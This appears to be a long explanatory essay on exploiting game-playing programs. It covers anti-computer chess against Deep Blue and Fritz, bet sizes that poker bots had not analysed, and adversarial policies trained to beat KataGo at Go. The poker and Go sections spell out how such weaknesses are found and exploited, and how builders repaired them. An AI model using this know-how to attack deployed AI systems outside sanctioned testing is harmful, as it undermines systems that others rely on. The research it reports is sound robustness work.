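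None of this shows whether ratings predict Freestyle results *as well as* they predict classical ones. To find out, someone would have to use players' earlier ratings to forecast many games of both kinds and compare the errors. More Freestyle games are coming. ChessBase's *Road to Weissenhaus 2027* (2026) says the field for the next championship will be complete by 7 January.

### Unequal starting positions

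A random draw can also give one side a better position. When Barthelemy had Stockfish evaluate all 960 starting positions, White was ahead in 959 of them, by an average of 0.33 of a pawn. The standard deviation was only 0.12, and the ordinary chess position, at 0.28, was close to the average. The most lopsided position gave White 0.81, but a deeper search cut that to about 0.5, so such extremes are unreliable.

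Barthelemy also tried to measure how hard each position is to play. Let Δ be the gap between the best move and the second best, in hundredths of a pawn. The difficulty of finding the best move, in bits, is

*S* = log₂(1 + e^(−Δ/10)).

Two equally good moves give 1 bit, a gap of 10 gives 0.45, and a gap of 50 gives almost nothing. The total over the first ten moves by each side ranges from 2.6 to 17.2 bits, and is 11.2 for ordinary chess. White's share is more than four bits larger than Black's in some starting positions, and more than four bits smaller in others.

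The formula's score is highest when two moves are equally good, and a player then loses nothing by picking either. So it probably predicts how long players will think better than how often they will make mistakes. In 1,000 blitz games from Lichess, thinking time generally fell as the gap in quality between the two moves grew.

In 2022 FIDE dealt with unfair positions by having players use each one twice, with colours reversed. Friedel objects that players learn from the first game, so they have some preparation for the second. The 2026 rules gave each player White twice in a four-game match but did not require a second game from the same position.

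### Letting some preparation back in

Preparation would return if there were only a few possible starting positions, and some people want that. Friedel thinks preparation has produced many of the best ideas in chess, and complains that in Chess960 even grandmaster commentators had no idea what was going on. In about 2005 Kasparov suggested choosing ten interesting positions that players could study in advance, with the audience picking one just before each round. Friedel proposed a single new position each year, announced on 1 November.

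The memory estimate suggests that with only ten starting positions, the same memory would cover the first 13 single moves from each, rather than five. If only one position were used each year, a professional team could build a complete file on it within months.

Even with all 960 positions in use, announcing the starting position a day early would give everyone enough time to prepare with today's engines. Chess960 therefore depends on the late draw and the ban on engines as much as on the number of positions to prevent preparation.

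Who chooses the positions also matters. Fischer liked the ten-position plan until he heard it was Kasparov's, and then suspected a trick: "He has preparation for special positions or something." A random draw from the full set removes that worry.

### Changing the rules and changing a move

A surprise such as Sindarov's Dragon takes one opponent out of preparation for one game, but it usually means playing a somewhat weaker move, and the next opponent can study it. Shuffling the pieces doesn't require either player to make that concession, because both sides start from the same arrangement, and nobody can study the next starting position before it is drawn.

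Only a rule-maker can impose a shuffled starting position. A player who is behind in preparation cannot insist on one, and a well-prepared opponent has good reason to refuse. The rule-maker cannot choose which player benefits, because the change deprives both of their prepared analysis, and the better-prepared player loses more.

Shuffling the starting position helps much less when the opponent is itself a computer. Friedel arranged Chess960 matches between grandmasters and programs, hoping that people would do better when the programs couldn't use their opening books, but found the results disappointing. The starting positions were new to both sides, which weakened the people's play far more than the programs'.

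The similar Lichess ratings that Mészáros and colleagues' network had at Chess960 and ordinary chess do not show that shuffling hurts people as much as it hurts the network. The network faced very different opponents in the two games. Mészáros and colleagues report that people played 57% of its Chess960 games but only 14% of its fast games of ordinary chess, and that its Chess960 opponents had higher ratings on average (2041 against 1572).

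## Playing against chess programs: closed positions and odd openings

Shuffling the pieces takes away a program's opening book but leaves its search intact. In the 1990s, when programs were just reaching the level of the best players, people looked for ways to exploit the limits of both the book and the search, which they called anti-computer chess.

### How a program of the 1990s chose its moves

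Deep Blue, the IBM machine that played Kasparov in 1996 and 1997, had an opening book of about 4,000 positions (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, *Deep Blue*, 2001). Grandmasters, chiefly Joel Benjamin, chose the moves by hand, and the machine checked every position overnight.

Outside its opening book, Deep Blue had to search. In three minutes the 1997 machine could search every line to an average depth of 12.2 ply (single moves by one side), or about six moves by each side. An evaluation function then scored the position at the end of each line by adding up values for about 8,000 features, such as a piece on a particular square. The program worked backwards from these scores, assuming that each side would choose its best move.

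If White has a plan that wins a piece in 20 ply, a 12-ply search stops eight ply too early, at a limit programmers call the horizon. The loss of the piece therefore affects none of the scores, and the program will play as if there were no threat unless its evaluation function penalises the position for some other reason.

The program's search horizon moves forward as the game goes on. *Kasparov vs. DEEP BLUE* points out that the machine will detect a trap long before it closes. In the example, the search reaches the loss after eight ply, with 12 ply left to prevent it. The trap works only if the program can no longer avoid the loss by then.

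Faster hardware extends a program's search horizon only slightly. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, and even if the program skips every line it safely can, each extra ply multiplies the work by about √35, or roughly six. Doubling the speed therefore adds only about 0.4 of a ply (log 2 / log 6).

Deep Blue looked much further ahead when moves were forcing. A check or a capture leaves few sensible replies, so following such lines takes little computation, and Campbell and colleagues estimate that Deep Blue searched some of them to nearly 40 ply. It did not extend its search in this way for quiet plans, such as moving a knight to a better square before advancing a pawn.

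One way to play against a program is to leave its opening book early, so that it has to find its own moves. Another is to keep the position closed, with the pawns blocking each other in the centre. There are then few captures to calculate, and plans take so many moves that the program has to rely on its evaluation function.

Deep Blue was hard to take out of known openings because it used a database of 700,000 grandmaster games in addition to its opening book. When a position was not in the book, the search gave a bonus of up to half a pawn to moves that grandmasters had often played successfully. In the second game of the 1996 match, a configuration error left the machine without its opening book. It still followed opening theory to move 13, although it lost the game.

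Programs were also improving quickly. At the yearly Aegon tournaments in The Hague, where people played only against programs, the human score fell from 62% in 1991 to 50% in 1994 and 46% in 1996. It fell even though masters and grandmasters had joined the human teams, which at first consisted mainly of local players and specialists in anti-computer chess. The human score recovered to just under 50% in 1997, when Yona Kosashvili won all six of his games.

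### Fritz against the Deep Blue prototype

The prototype lost to Fritz 3 at the 1995 world computer championship after reaching a gap in its opening book. In a Sicilian Defence, Fritz, playing Black, pushed a pawn to f4 on move 12, before the usual bishop move to g7. Hsu (1995), in *Deep Blue vs Kasparov, and some thoughts on 8th WCCC*, explains that his team's game database included this move order, along with a warning that White should not castle. But the book the team's software generated from the database stopped right after the pawn move, and the prototype castled.

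The missing book line was only one of the prototype's problems. Its chips could not detect repeated positions, so its search missed that castling allowed Fritz at least a draw by repetition. Later the machine chose the pawn move g3, which might have saved the game, but the phone connection failed at that moment. After the restart it had too little time to find the move again. Engine analysis in *The blunders in 1995 chess programs, Deep Blue vs fritz* puts White about six pawns behind by move 16.

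The unusual move order hurt only the prototype, because Fritz's opening book had been prepared for it. Before that round, Hsu had estimated his team's chance of winning the tournament at about 90%, partly because the prototype had easily beaten Fritz in test games. Game-AI Forum's *8th World Computer Chess Championship* lists Fritz, running on an ordinary 90 MHz Pentium, as champion after a play-off, with the prototype third. Hsu promised to take book preparation very seriously from then on. By 1997, Benjamin was working full-time with the team, which also had new chips that detected repetitions.

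### Kasparov against Deep Blue

Kasparov lost the first game of the 1996 match and then changed his approach. According to ChessBase's *25 years ago*, he chose plans too long for the machine to calculate and reordered his opening moves to get it out of its book early. He won the match 4–2.

IBM then more than doubled the number of chips and redesigned the evaluation function, partly to correct faults that Kasparov had exposed. He could not study the new machine's play before the rematch in May 1997. He told the journalist Peter Doggers, in *Kasparov On Facing Deep Blue*, that his contract gave him access only to games from official competitions, and the new machine had played none.

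Kasparov started with a quiet opening that The Independent's *Chess* calls an "anti-computer special". It kept the two sides' pieces apart, as intended. He later gave up a rook for a minor piece and a pawn, in the kind of position where programs tended to overrate material, and won without moving a piece beyond his own half of the board.

For game 2 Kasparov chose a closed line of the Ruy Lopez, one of the oldest openings. Khodarkovsky and Shamkovich report in *A new era* that he expected this variation to be missing from Deep Blue's database. But Deep Blue took its first nine moves from its book and the next eight directly from the grandmaster games, without searching. Kasparov did not leave the database until move 19, by which time Deep Blue had a comfortable position.

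The closed position did not help Kasparov either. Older programs gave a rook little credit for standing behind its own pawn. Deep Blue's new evaluation function gave the rook about half the credit it would get on an open file if the pawn could open the file by capturing an enemy pawn. Campbell and colleagues say this feature was critically important in game 2, which Deep Blue won.

Deep Blue's search still had a horizon, though. Kasparov resigned in a position where he could have forced a draw by perpetual check. Schaeffer and Plaat (1997), in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, explain that the draw lay slightly too deep for the machine's search, although Hsu later attributed the oversight to a bug. Kasparov told Doggers that he would have played on against a person, but assumed the machine could not have missed a draw.

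Kasparov opened Game 3 with the pawn move 1.d3, only the tenth most popular of White's 20 possible first moves. He thought Deep Blue would play the opening badly without its book, and he soon had a dominating position. He then sacrificed a pawn, the players traded queens, and the game ended in a draw.

In game 4 Kasparov used an unusual defence and, according to the grandmaster John Nunn, built a barrier of pawns on light squares in case the centre became blocked. Deep Blue played without a plan and got into trouble, but Kasparov ran short of time, missed at least one win and drew. He had the better of game 5 too, but drew again.

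In game 6, with the match level, Kasparov played the Caro-Kann Defence, an opening he rarely used. On move 7 he pushed a pawn to h6, attacking a white knight. Deep Blue could retreat the knight, which would have given Kasparov a comfortable game, or sacrifice it for the pawn on e6. The sacrifice exposes Black's king, but the benefits come slowly, and programs of the time had trouble finding it on their own. Deep Blue had the sacrifice in its opening book and played 8.Nxe6. Kasparov resigned on move 19.

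Schaeffer and Plaat think Kasparov played two moves in the wrong order. The chess column in The Spectator (1997) noted that an openings manual he co-wrote in 1989 had condemned the pawn move, so he should have known better. But Kasparov told Doggers, "I just believed it would never take on e6." His team had studied a commercial program, believing that Deep Blue used the same openings, and he remembered seeing the knight retreat there. If that is right, he was relying on a gap in the commercial program that Deep Blue did not share.

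People still disagree about when the sacrifice entered the book. Miguel Illescas, a grandmaster on IBM's team, once said that Benjamin had asked him to analyse the position on the morning of the game. Hsu and Benjamin say the sacrifice had been in the book for weeks, and Illescas later deferred to Benjamin.

Kasparov pointed out to Doggers that he lost only the two games in which he played a "normal" opening. He scored 2½ out of 4 in the others. But he had Black in both losses and played an odd opening in all three of his games with White, so the comparison partly reflects the advantage of moving first.

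Kasparov's odd openings had some effect on Deep Blue. Campbell and colleagues report that none of the opening lines prepared specially for him came up in the match. But Kasparov also gave up his own preparation, and the grandmaster Yasser Seirawan says in *1997 Rematch* that the unfamiliar openings led to positions that did not suit Kasparov. Since he failed to win any of the three promising positions he reached in games 3 to 5, the odd openings probably hurt him at least as much as the program. Kasparov concluded that the usual anti-computer strategy had worked perfectly in game 1, "but never again for the rest of the match".

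### Kramnik against Deep Fritz

Vladimir Kramnik, who took the world title from Kasparov in 2000, had much better conditions against the program Deep Fritz in Bahrain in 2002. The programmers had to stop changing the code some time before the match, and Kramnik had a copy to practise against for several months. If a game lasted more than 56 moves, he could adjourn it and analyse the position overnight with his copy.

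Kramnik won games 2 and 3 by playing slowly for long-term advantages that lay beyond the reach of Deep Fritz's search. He blundered and lost game 5. In game 6 he had the better position but sacrificed a piece for an attack, which led to the sort of calculation that programs do best. Deep Fritz defended accurately and Kramnik resigned, although later analysis suggests that the program probably could not have forced a win.

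The match ended 4–4. Kramnik's slow play had clearly caused the program trouble, and he had not needed strange opening moves. Game 6 went badly for him because he abandoned slow play.

Kramnik played a newer Deep Fritz in Bonn in 2006, when he was still world champion. He again received a copy in advance, though the final version had an updated opening book. During the games he could watch the program's screen while it played from its book, so he knew when it had left stored analysis.

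Slow positional play didn't win Kramnik a game this time. He aimed for it in the first five games and drew four, though some commentators thought he missed a win in the first. He lost game 2 by overlooking a checkmate in one move in an even position. He needed a win in the last game, so he chose the sharper Sicilian Defence, but he lost badly and Deep Fritz won the match 4–2. His slow play hadn't caused the blunder in game 2, but it no longer gave him winning positions often enough to make up for an occasional mistake like that.

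### What closed the gap

Search speed cannot explain why chess programs improved after Deep Blue. Deep Blue examined an average of 126 million positions a second in its longer searches, while Deep Fritz examined about 8 million in 2006. In 2009 Pocket Fritz 4, a program on a mobile phone, won a master tournament in Buenos Aires with nine wins and a draw while examining fewer than 20,000 positions a second.

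Programs had become better at choosing which lines to search. One method is to let a side skip its turn during the search. If that side still has a good enough position, the program treats the line as good for it and stops searching there, which leaves time to search deeper elsewhere. Deep Blue's builders did not use such pruning methods because early research had not convinced them, but in 2001 they acknowledged that pruning might have improved the machine significantly.

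Programs also became better at evaluating positions, which mattered most in closed ones. Deep Blue's builders had set most of its evaluation values by hand. When they used a learning method to check the values for pawns sheltering the king, they found that their settings were consistently too low and raised them before the 1997 match. AlphaZero later learned its entire evaluation from self-play, and Stockfish adopted a neural network in 2020. Such programs can recognise a long-term advantage without calculating the moves that would exploit it.

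A program that evaluates positions well also depends less on an opening book. Modern engines find the sacrifice from game 6 without one, so Kasparov's bet would fail today.

Kasparov's defeat inspired the invention of Arimaa, a board game in which each turn consists of up to four steps. This gives a program far more possibilities to search, so it can't search as far ahead. The change only delayed the programs, which overtook the best human players in 2015.

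### Odds matches and blocked positions

Ruslan Ponomariov's victory over Fritz on 21 November 2005 is the last known win by a person against a leading chess program under normal tournament conditions. For a contest to be even, the program now has to start with less material, which players call giving odds.

In 2008 the program Rybka played Vadim Milov, then ranked 28th in the world. Milov lost their two games without a handicap by 1½–½, but won by the same score when he moved first and Rybka started a pawn down. In 2020 the engine Komodo started a knight down against the Australian grandmaster David Smerdon and lost 5–1. Later that year, a version of Komodo with a neural network started two pawns down against Nakamura in eight 15-minute games. Nakamura drew three and lost five.

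These results suggest that by 2020 a grandmaster needed more than two pawns, but perhaps less than a knight, to have an even chance in fast games. This estimate is rough because the players and the versions of Komodo differed. The results are also of little use for judging anti-computer chess, because a player who is a knight ahead usually wants to exchange pieces, even though this leaves the program fewer moves to search and lets it look further ahead.

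A completely blocked position can still mislead an engine. If neither side can break through, the program finds the same material at the end of every line, however deep it searches, so an engine that is a rook ahead may report a winning advantage in a drawn position. A player can claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or pawn move, but that is 100 ply away. A neural network can learn to recognise such positions, though it may fail on an arrangement unlike those in its training.

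Keeping the position closed usually gets a person a draw at most, but Nakamura beat Rybka this way in a three-minute online game in 2008. He kept the position blocked until the 50-move limit came within the program's search. Rybka, which was ahead on material, then gave some of it up to avoid the draw, and lost.

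## Poker: bet sizes the program had not analysed

A chess program can search from any position, so it loses little when an opponent takes it out of its opening book. For most of a hand, the leading poker programs of the early 2010s instead looked up their moves in a strategy that their builders had computed in advance. That strategy covered only a few of the bets an opponent could make, so an opponent could take the program outside it at any moment by betting an unusual amount.

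### Why programs analysed only a few bets

These programs played heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, a two-player form of poker. Each player gets two private cards, and five shared cards appear in three stages. There are four rounds of betting, one before the first stage and one after each stage. A player facing a bet can fold and give up the pot, call by matching the bet, or raise. "No-limit" means a player can bet any whole number of chips above a minimum, up to everything they have left (going all-in).

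In the matches described below, both players started each hand with 20,000 chips. Before the betting, one player put in 50 chips and the other put in the big blind of 100. Researchers often measure results in thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand. A player who folded every hand would lose 750 mbb per hand.

In a *Science* paper on their program Libratus, Brown and Sandholm (2017) put the number of decision points in this game at 10¹⁶¹, compared with about 10¹³ when every bet has a fixed size. *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games* (2013) explains that no computer could step through all the betting sequences, and counts them indirectly.

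Builders therefore solved a smaller model of the game. They grouped similar hands together and allowed only a few bet sizes, mostly simple fractions or multiples of the pot. The program played a huge number of hands against itself in this model. At each decision, it kept a running total of how much better each alternative would have done, and chose those with high totals more often. Its average strategy gradually approached an equilibrium of the smaller game.

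During a match, the program rounded any bet size it had not analysed to a nearby size in its model and replied as if the opponent had bet that amount. Researchers call this action translation. Brown and Sandholm point out that treating a bet of $101 as $100 does little harm, but the best reply to $150 is probably quite different from the best reply to either $100 or $200.

### A worked example of a rounding error

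Suppose the pot holds 100 chips, this is the last bet of the hand, and the program's model contains only bets of 50 and 100. A player who calls a bet of *b* risks *b* chips to win 100 + *b*, so calling breaks even when the chance of winning is *b*/(100 + 2*b*).

The program must also call often enough to make bluffing unprofitable. A bluff with a worthless hand wins 100 chips if the program folds and loses *b* if it calls, so the bluff breaks even when the program calls with probability 100/(100 + *b*).

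| Bet into a pot of 100 | Chance of winning needed to call | How often to call |
|---|---|---|
| 50 (in the model) | 25.0% | 66.7% |
| 70 | 29.2% | 58.8% |
| 80 | 30.8% | 55.6% |
| 100 (in the model) | 33.3% | 50.0% |

If the opponent bets 70, the program rounds the bet down to 50 and calls with a hand that has a 27% chance of winning, which loses 5.2 chips on average. If the opponent bets 80, the program rounds the bet up to 100 and folds a hand with a 32% chance, although calling would have gained 3.2 chips on average.

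An opponent who knows the rounding rule can choose a bet to suit their cards. With an unbeatable hand they bet 70, and the program calls two times in three, as it would for a bet of 50. This earns them 46.7 chips on average, compared with 41.2 if the program called at the right rate. With a worthless hand they bet 80, and the program folds half the time, as it would to a bet of 100. Each bluff earns 10 chips on average, compared with nothing if the program called at the right rate.

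Later programs made this harder by rounding at random. Sam Ganzfried, one of the three builders of a program called Claudico, gives the rule it used in *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em* (Ganzfried, 2015). If *x* is the opponent's bet as a fraction of the pot, and *A* and *B* are the nearest sizes below and above it in the model, the program treats the bet as *A* with probability

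*f*(*x*) = (*B* − *x*)(1 + *A*) / ((*B* − *A*)(1 + *x*)).

For the bet of 80, *x* is 0.8, *A* is 0.5 and *B* is 1, so *f* is 1/3. The program then calls 1/3 × 2/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 5/9 of the time, or 55.6%. This is the right rate, so the bluff no longer makes a profit.

Random rounding does not solve the problem when there are more bets to come. If the program treats the 80-chip bet as a 50-chip bet and calls, the pot holds 260 chips, but the program keeps using a strategy for a pot of 200.

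### Claudico

In April and May 2015, Claudico played 80,000 hands against four of the best specialists in this form of poker, at a casino in Pittsburgh. Its builders, at Carnegie Mellon University, had spent several months computing its strategy on 961 processor cores. The professionals won by 9.16 big blinds per 100 hands, or about 92 mbb per hand. The result was statistically significant at the 90% level but not at 95%, even though the professionals were paired, and each pair played the same hands from opposite sides to reduce the effect of luck.

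Ganzfried describes two hands that show how rounding could hurt Claudico's play. In the first, Claudico had put in nearly 10,000 of its 20,000 chips before any shared cards appeared. It had rounded a raise down, so it was using a strategy for a hand in which it had put in only about 7,000. It folded an ace and a four of the same suit. At the true pot size, it needed about a 25% chance of winning to justify calling, and it had about 33% against the opponent's pair of nines. If Claudico had put in 7,000, calling an all-in bet would have required 32.5%, so folding would have been much more reasonable.

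In the second hand, the opponent raised by slightly less than the smallest raise in Claudico's model. The rounding rule had about a 3% chance of treating this as a call, and it did so. Claudico later folded to an all-in bet while it was ahead, after putting in about three-quarters of its chips.

Ganzfried went over both hands with Doug Polk, one of the professionals, who agreed that the folds would have been reasonable if the pot had been the size Claudico's strategy assumed. Polk regarded this mismatch as Claudico's biggest weakness. It's impossible to tell from two hands how much of the loss came from rounding, but Ganzfried thinks such mistakes can add up against opponents who try to cause them.

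Adding bet sizes to the model would have narrowed the gaps between them, but a model with too many is too large to solve. Some programs from the University of Alberta tried to get back to a pot size they had analysed by making a bet that would otherwise have been a worse choice.

Claudico did better in the last betting round, where it computed a new strategy during play using the true pot size. Polk thought this was the strongest part of its game.

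### How much the gaps could cost

Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, tried to measure how badly such programs could lose. They wrote a simple test player called local best response, which can look up how the program would act with any hand. After each of the program's actions, the test player updates the probability that the program holds each of the 1,326 possible pairs of private cards. It then calculates, for each bet it could make, how often the program would fold and how often its own hand would win if neither player bet again. It chooses the bet with the best average result.

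The test player beat all four competition programs in the main test by more than 3,000 mbb per hand, over four times what they would have lost by folding every hand. It looks only one action ahead, so a perfect opponent would win at least as much. Two of the programs had come second and third in the 2016 computer poker competition, where the matches between the top three were all decided by less than 24 mbb per hand. Programs that look almost equal against each other can therefore have very large weaknesses that none of them is designed to look for.

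Most of these losses came from grouping different hands together, so they are weak evidence about the effect of unusual bets. Against Alberta's 2014 program, the test player won 4,789 mbb per hand using only bets from the program's own model. It did no better when Lisý and Bowling let it choose from 56 bet sizes, winning 4,675.

A fifth program isolates the effect of unusual bets, because it distinguished every hand but its model allowed only two bet sizes, the size of the pot and all-in. A perfect opponent restricted to those bets could have won only 90 mbb per hand, and the simple test player lost 536. With 56 sizes available in the last two rounds, the test player won 2,403. It still won 1,849 with only five sizes, which were the minimum bet, two, four and eight times the pot, and all-in. Random rounding only reduced the program's loss to 1,981, in a smaller sample.

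In principle, a player could win a great deal against a program like this by choosing bet sizes it had not analysed. But the test player knew the program's whole strategy, while a professional has to work it out from the hands they play.

### The first repair: solving the rest of the hand

Brown and Sandholm, who had also worked on Claudico, designed Libratus to handle such bets. From the third betting round on, it stopped following its stored strategy and solved the rest of the hand in real time, without grouping any cards. If the opponent then made a bet that was missing from its model, Libratus solved the hand again with that bet included, a method Brown and Sandholm call nested subgame solving.

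Solving only part of a poker hand is harder than analysing a chess position, because the right play can depend on options the opponent did not take. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) illustrates this with a coin game. One player sees how the coin landed and can sell it or let the other player guess. The first player wins $1 if the guess is wrong and loses $1 if it is right. If selling is worth 50 cents to the first player with heads and minus 50 cents with tails, the second player should guess heads 25% of the time. If those two values are swapped, the second player should guess heads 75% of the time, even though the payoffs for guessing are the same.

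Libratus therefore had to take into account what the opponent could have gained from a more ordinary bet. If the opponent bet 80 into a pot of 100 and the model contained only 50 and 100, it went through these steps:

1. It added a bet of exactly 80 to its model, with the true pot size.
2. It calculated how likely it was to hold each possible hand, given how it had played so far.
3. For each hand the opponent might hold, it estimated from the existing strategy what the opponent could have earned by choosing the best option already in the model.
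4. It solved the rest of the hand, looking for replies that would leave the opponent no better off for having bet 80, whatever cards they held.

If the opponent made another unusual bet later in the hand, Libratus repeated the process. The estimates in step 3 do not have to be perfect. Brown and Sandholm prove, for one version of the method, that if every estimate is off by at most Δ, the new strategy's exploitability is at most 2Δ above the lowest achievable by changing the strategy in that part of the game.

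They tested nested solving in a small poker game with bets of half the pot, three-quarters of the pot and the full pot. The program's model left out the three-quarters bet. They then calculated the program's exploitability when the opponent could use all three sizes:

| How the program replied to the missing bet | Exploitability (mbb per hand) |
|---|---|
| Random rounding | 1,465 |
| Resolve | 150.2 |
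| Reach-Maxmargin, solving from before the bet | 149.2 |
| Unsafe solving | 148.3 |
| Maxmargin | 122.0 |
| Reach-Maxmargin | 119.1 |

Resolve is meant only to stop the opponent from gaining from the unusual bet, while Maxmargin is meant to make the opponent as much worse off as possible. The Reach version also guards less against hands that the opponent could hold only after an earlier mistake. Unsafe solving assumes that the opponent has followed the program's stored strategy up to that point. It did fairly well here, but in another test, with no missing bets, it raised exploitability from 41 to 397 mbb per hand.

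The best of these methods cut the loss from a bet size the program had not analysed by 92%. The choice of method mattered much less than the decision to stop rounding.

Unusual bets gain much less when the player doesn't aim them at a particular weakness. In test matches, Libratus beat the previous leading program, Baby Tartanian8, by 59 mbb per hand using only bet sizes that the older program had analysed, and by 63 when it could use other sizes too. The difference of 4 is far smaller than the margin of error of 28 on each figure, even though Baby Tartanian8 rounded every unfamiliar bet to a size it had analysed.

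### The second repair: overnight answers to common bets

In the first two betting rounds, too much of the hand remained for Libratus to solve during play, so it usually followed its stored strategy and rounded unfamiliar bets to a nearby size in its model. The model had many bet sizes for these rounds, so the rounding errors were small, but the professionals could still look for them.

Each night Libratus went through the bets its opponents had made that day in the first round. It ranked the sizes by how often the players had used them and how far they were from the nearest size in its model. It then picked three, about as many as it could finish in 24 hours, and computed a full strategy for replying to each. If a reply strategy was accurate enough by morning, Libratus added it to the stored strategy and no longer had to round that bet.

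Libratus did not try to work out how its opponents played. Sandholm and Brown (2017) explain in *Science AMA Series*, a public question-and-answer session, that it never looked at its opponents' cards, even when they revealed them. A program that adapts to exploit one opponent's habits becomes vulnerable if those habits change, whereas an accurate response to a new bet size is useful against any opponent.

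### Why the professionals could not keep a gap open

Libratus played four professionals in January 2017, over 20 days and 120,000 hands. Two of them, Dong Kim and Jason Les, had been on the team that beat Claudico. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros* describes the players studying and planning together throughout the match.

The four players also saw far more of their opponent's cards than poker players normally do. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes an interview in which Brown recalls giving them a log each evening of every hand Libratus had held. In an ordinary match, a player sees the opponent's cards in perhaps a third of hands. Libratus still won by 147 mbb per hand and beat each of the four individually.

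Sandholm says the professionals became more aggressive early in the hand, no doubt to avoid the later rounds, where Libratus was strongest. The early rounds were also the right place to look for weaknesses, because Libratus still rounded bets there to sizes it had analysed. But if they used a bet size there regularly, Libratus was likely to analyse it the next night.

A gap earned the players most if they used it often and the bet was far from any size Libratus had analysed. Libratus used the same two measures to decide what to repair, so the players' bets revealed where its strategy most needed work. A gap they used rarely might have lasted longer, but it would have earned them little.

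The players also needed much more evidence than Libratus, which only had to count their bets, whether or not those bets had made money. Poker results depend so heavily on luck that a lead of 9.16 big blinds per 100 hands over Claudico had not reached 95% significance after 80,000 hands. If luck played a similar part in 2017, a lead would have had to exceed about 33 big blinds per 100 hands to reach that level in a single day's 6,000 hands. The logs must have helped the players find mistakes sooner than results alone would have. Still, GeekWire quotes Jimmy Chou, one of the professionals, as saying, "It's been taxing on us to try to find weaknesses."

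The players might have done better by spreading their early bets over many unusual sizes, because Libratus could work out responses to only about three of them a night. But that would have made it even harder for the players to learn which sizes worked, and it would have gained them little in the last two betting rounds, where Libratus could work out a response to a new size during the hand.

It is hard to tell how much the overnight repairs contributed. Solving during play gave Libratus a large benefit in the test matches against Baby Tartanian8, so it might well have won without the repairs. Still, Libratus could close some of its own gaps overnight, much as a chess player can look up a surprise sideline after the game, whereas Claudico had to wait for its builders to make repairs.

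Libratus also used bet sizes that were unfamiliar to the professionals. Sandholm and Brown say that people typically bet between half the pot and the full pot, while Libratus bet anything from a tenth of the pot to 20 times the pot. Brown remembers players with the second-best possible hand spending five minutes deciding whether to call a huge bet. In the later rounds, Libratus shifted all its bet sizes by a random amount of up to 8% from one hand to the next, so the players had to keep adjusting.

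### Poker programs in 2026

Unusual bet sizes no longer gain much against the best programs. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that computes its strategy during play for any bet size and any number of chips. In 2022 it beat Slumbot, the last winner of the computer poker competition, by 194 mbb per hand. Slumbot still relies on a stored strategy with a limited set of bets, which leaves it vulnerable to bets outside that set. Professionals now train with programs too, and according to Brown, very large bets have become much more popular among them since 2017.

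General-purpose language models are much weaker at poker. The best one that Provost and colleagues tested, GPT-5.3, lost 160 mbb per hand to their agent, while GPT-4 lost 1,362. GPT-5.3 misread its own cards in about 2% of hands, and it varied its play so little that an opponent could often guess what it held. In *PokerSkill*, Li, Wang and Huang (2026) gave a later model, GPT-5.5, advice that expert players had written for each type of situation. This cut its loss from 132 mbb per hand to 57. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

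## Go: amateurs who beat superhuman programs

The professionals who played Libratus knew to look for weaknesses in how it handled unusual bets, but Go players had no such clue about KataGo. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, came out in 2019, and professionals and amateurs studied with it for about three years without finding a reliable way to beat it. Researchers then trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. It won by surrounding a ring of KataGo's stones, which KataGo rated as safe until just before it lost them. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, studied the second program's games and learned to win the same way without a computer.

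### Groups, liberties and eyes

Two players take turns placing stones on the intersections of a board with 19 lines in each direction. A stone stays where it is unless the opponent captures it. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to the group along the lines are its liberties. A lone stone in the middle of the board has four liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures it and takes its stones off the board.

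An eye is an empty point that a group encloses. A stone played there has no liberties, so playing it helps the opponent only if it removes the group's last liberty. If a group has one eye, the opponent can fill the group's other liberties and then capture it by playing in the eye. If it has two, the opponent would have to fill both at once, so the group is permanently safe. Players call a group dead when it can't avoid capture, even while its stones are still on the board.

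The game ends when both players pass. Under the scoring rules in the experiments below, players get a point for each of their stones on the board and each empty intersection that only they surround, and White gets 6.5 extra points for moving second. Capturing 40 stones swings the score by about 80 points, because one player loses about 40 points and the other gains about 40.

### How KataGo loses a ring of stones

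A cyclic group connects back to itself, forming a ring around some enemy stones, whereas most groups branch like a tree. If the opponent also surrounds the ring from outside, the ring's owner has to break out or capture enemy stones before the ring runs out of liberties.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical game in which KataGo played Black, using 1,600 search visits per move. White, the program trained to beat it, played poor moves from the start, and before move 10 KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 90%. On move 20 White began building a small square group that a good player would normally consider dead. Elsewhere White mostly stayed near the edges and left the centre to Black.

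At move 74 White began using the dead-looking stones to surround Black. Over roughly the next hundred moves, Black's stones in the top left closed into an isolated ring. Before move 189 Black could still have saved the ring with a simple move. Wang and colleagues think a person who had played for only a few months might have found it, but KataGo played elsewhere. After move 189 nothing could save the ring, and its loss decided the game.

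For most of a game like this, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate often collapses only one move before the capture, when it's too late to prevent it.

An example with invented numbers shows how a ring can be lost several moves before it is captured. Suppose the black ring has three liberties, the white group inside it has three others, and it is Black's turn. Black can win the race by starting to fill the white group's liberties now. If Black plays elsewhere, White reduces the ring to two liberties and wins the race by one move. A player who mistakenly counted each of the ring's liberties twice would think it had six and see no need to hurry.

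David Wu, who created KataGo, suspects that its network makes roughly this mistake. He thinks the network passes information around the ring without marking where it started, so it counts the same liberties again and again. Wang and colleagues showed that the ring shape, at least, matters. In some positions, they broke the ring by changing the colour of one stone. This hardly affected the game, but many versions of KataGo then evaluated the position very differently.

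### Training a program to beat one opponent

An adversarial policy is a strategy trained to beat one system, and it may be poor against other opponents. Wang and colleagues trained theirs in games against a copy of KataGo that did not change. The adversary learned only from its own moves because the aim was to exploit KataGo, not imitate it.

The adversary also searched differently from a self-play program, which picks its opponent's moves in the search the same way it picks its own. At each of KataGo's turns in the search, the adversary ran KataGo's network and took a move from its output. Wang and colleagues had to be able to run the network on any position, but they did not use the numbers inside it. Anyone who has downloaded KataGo can run it in this way.

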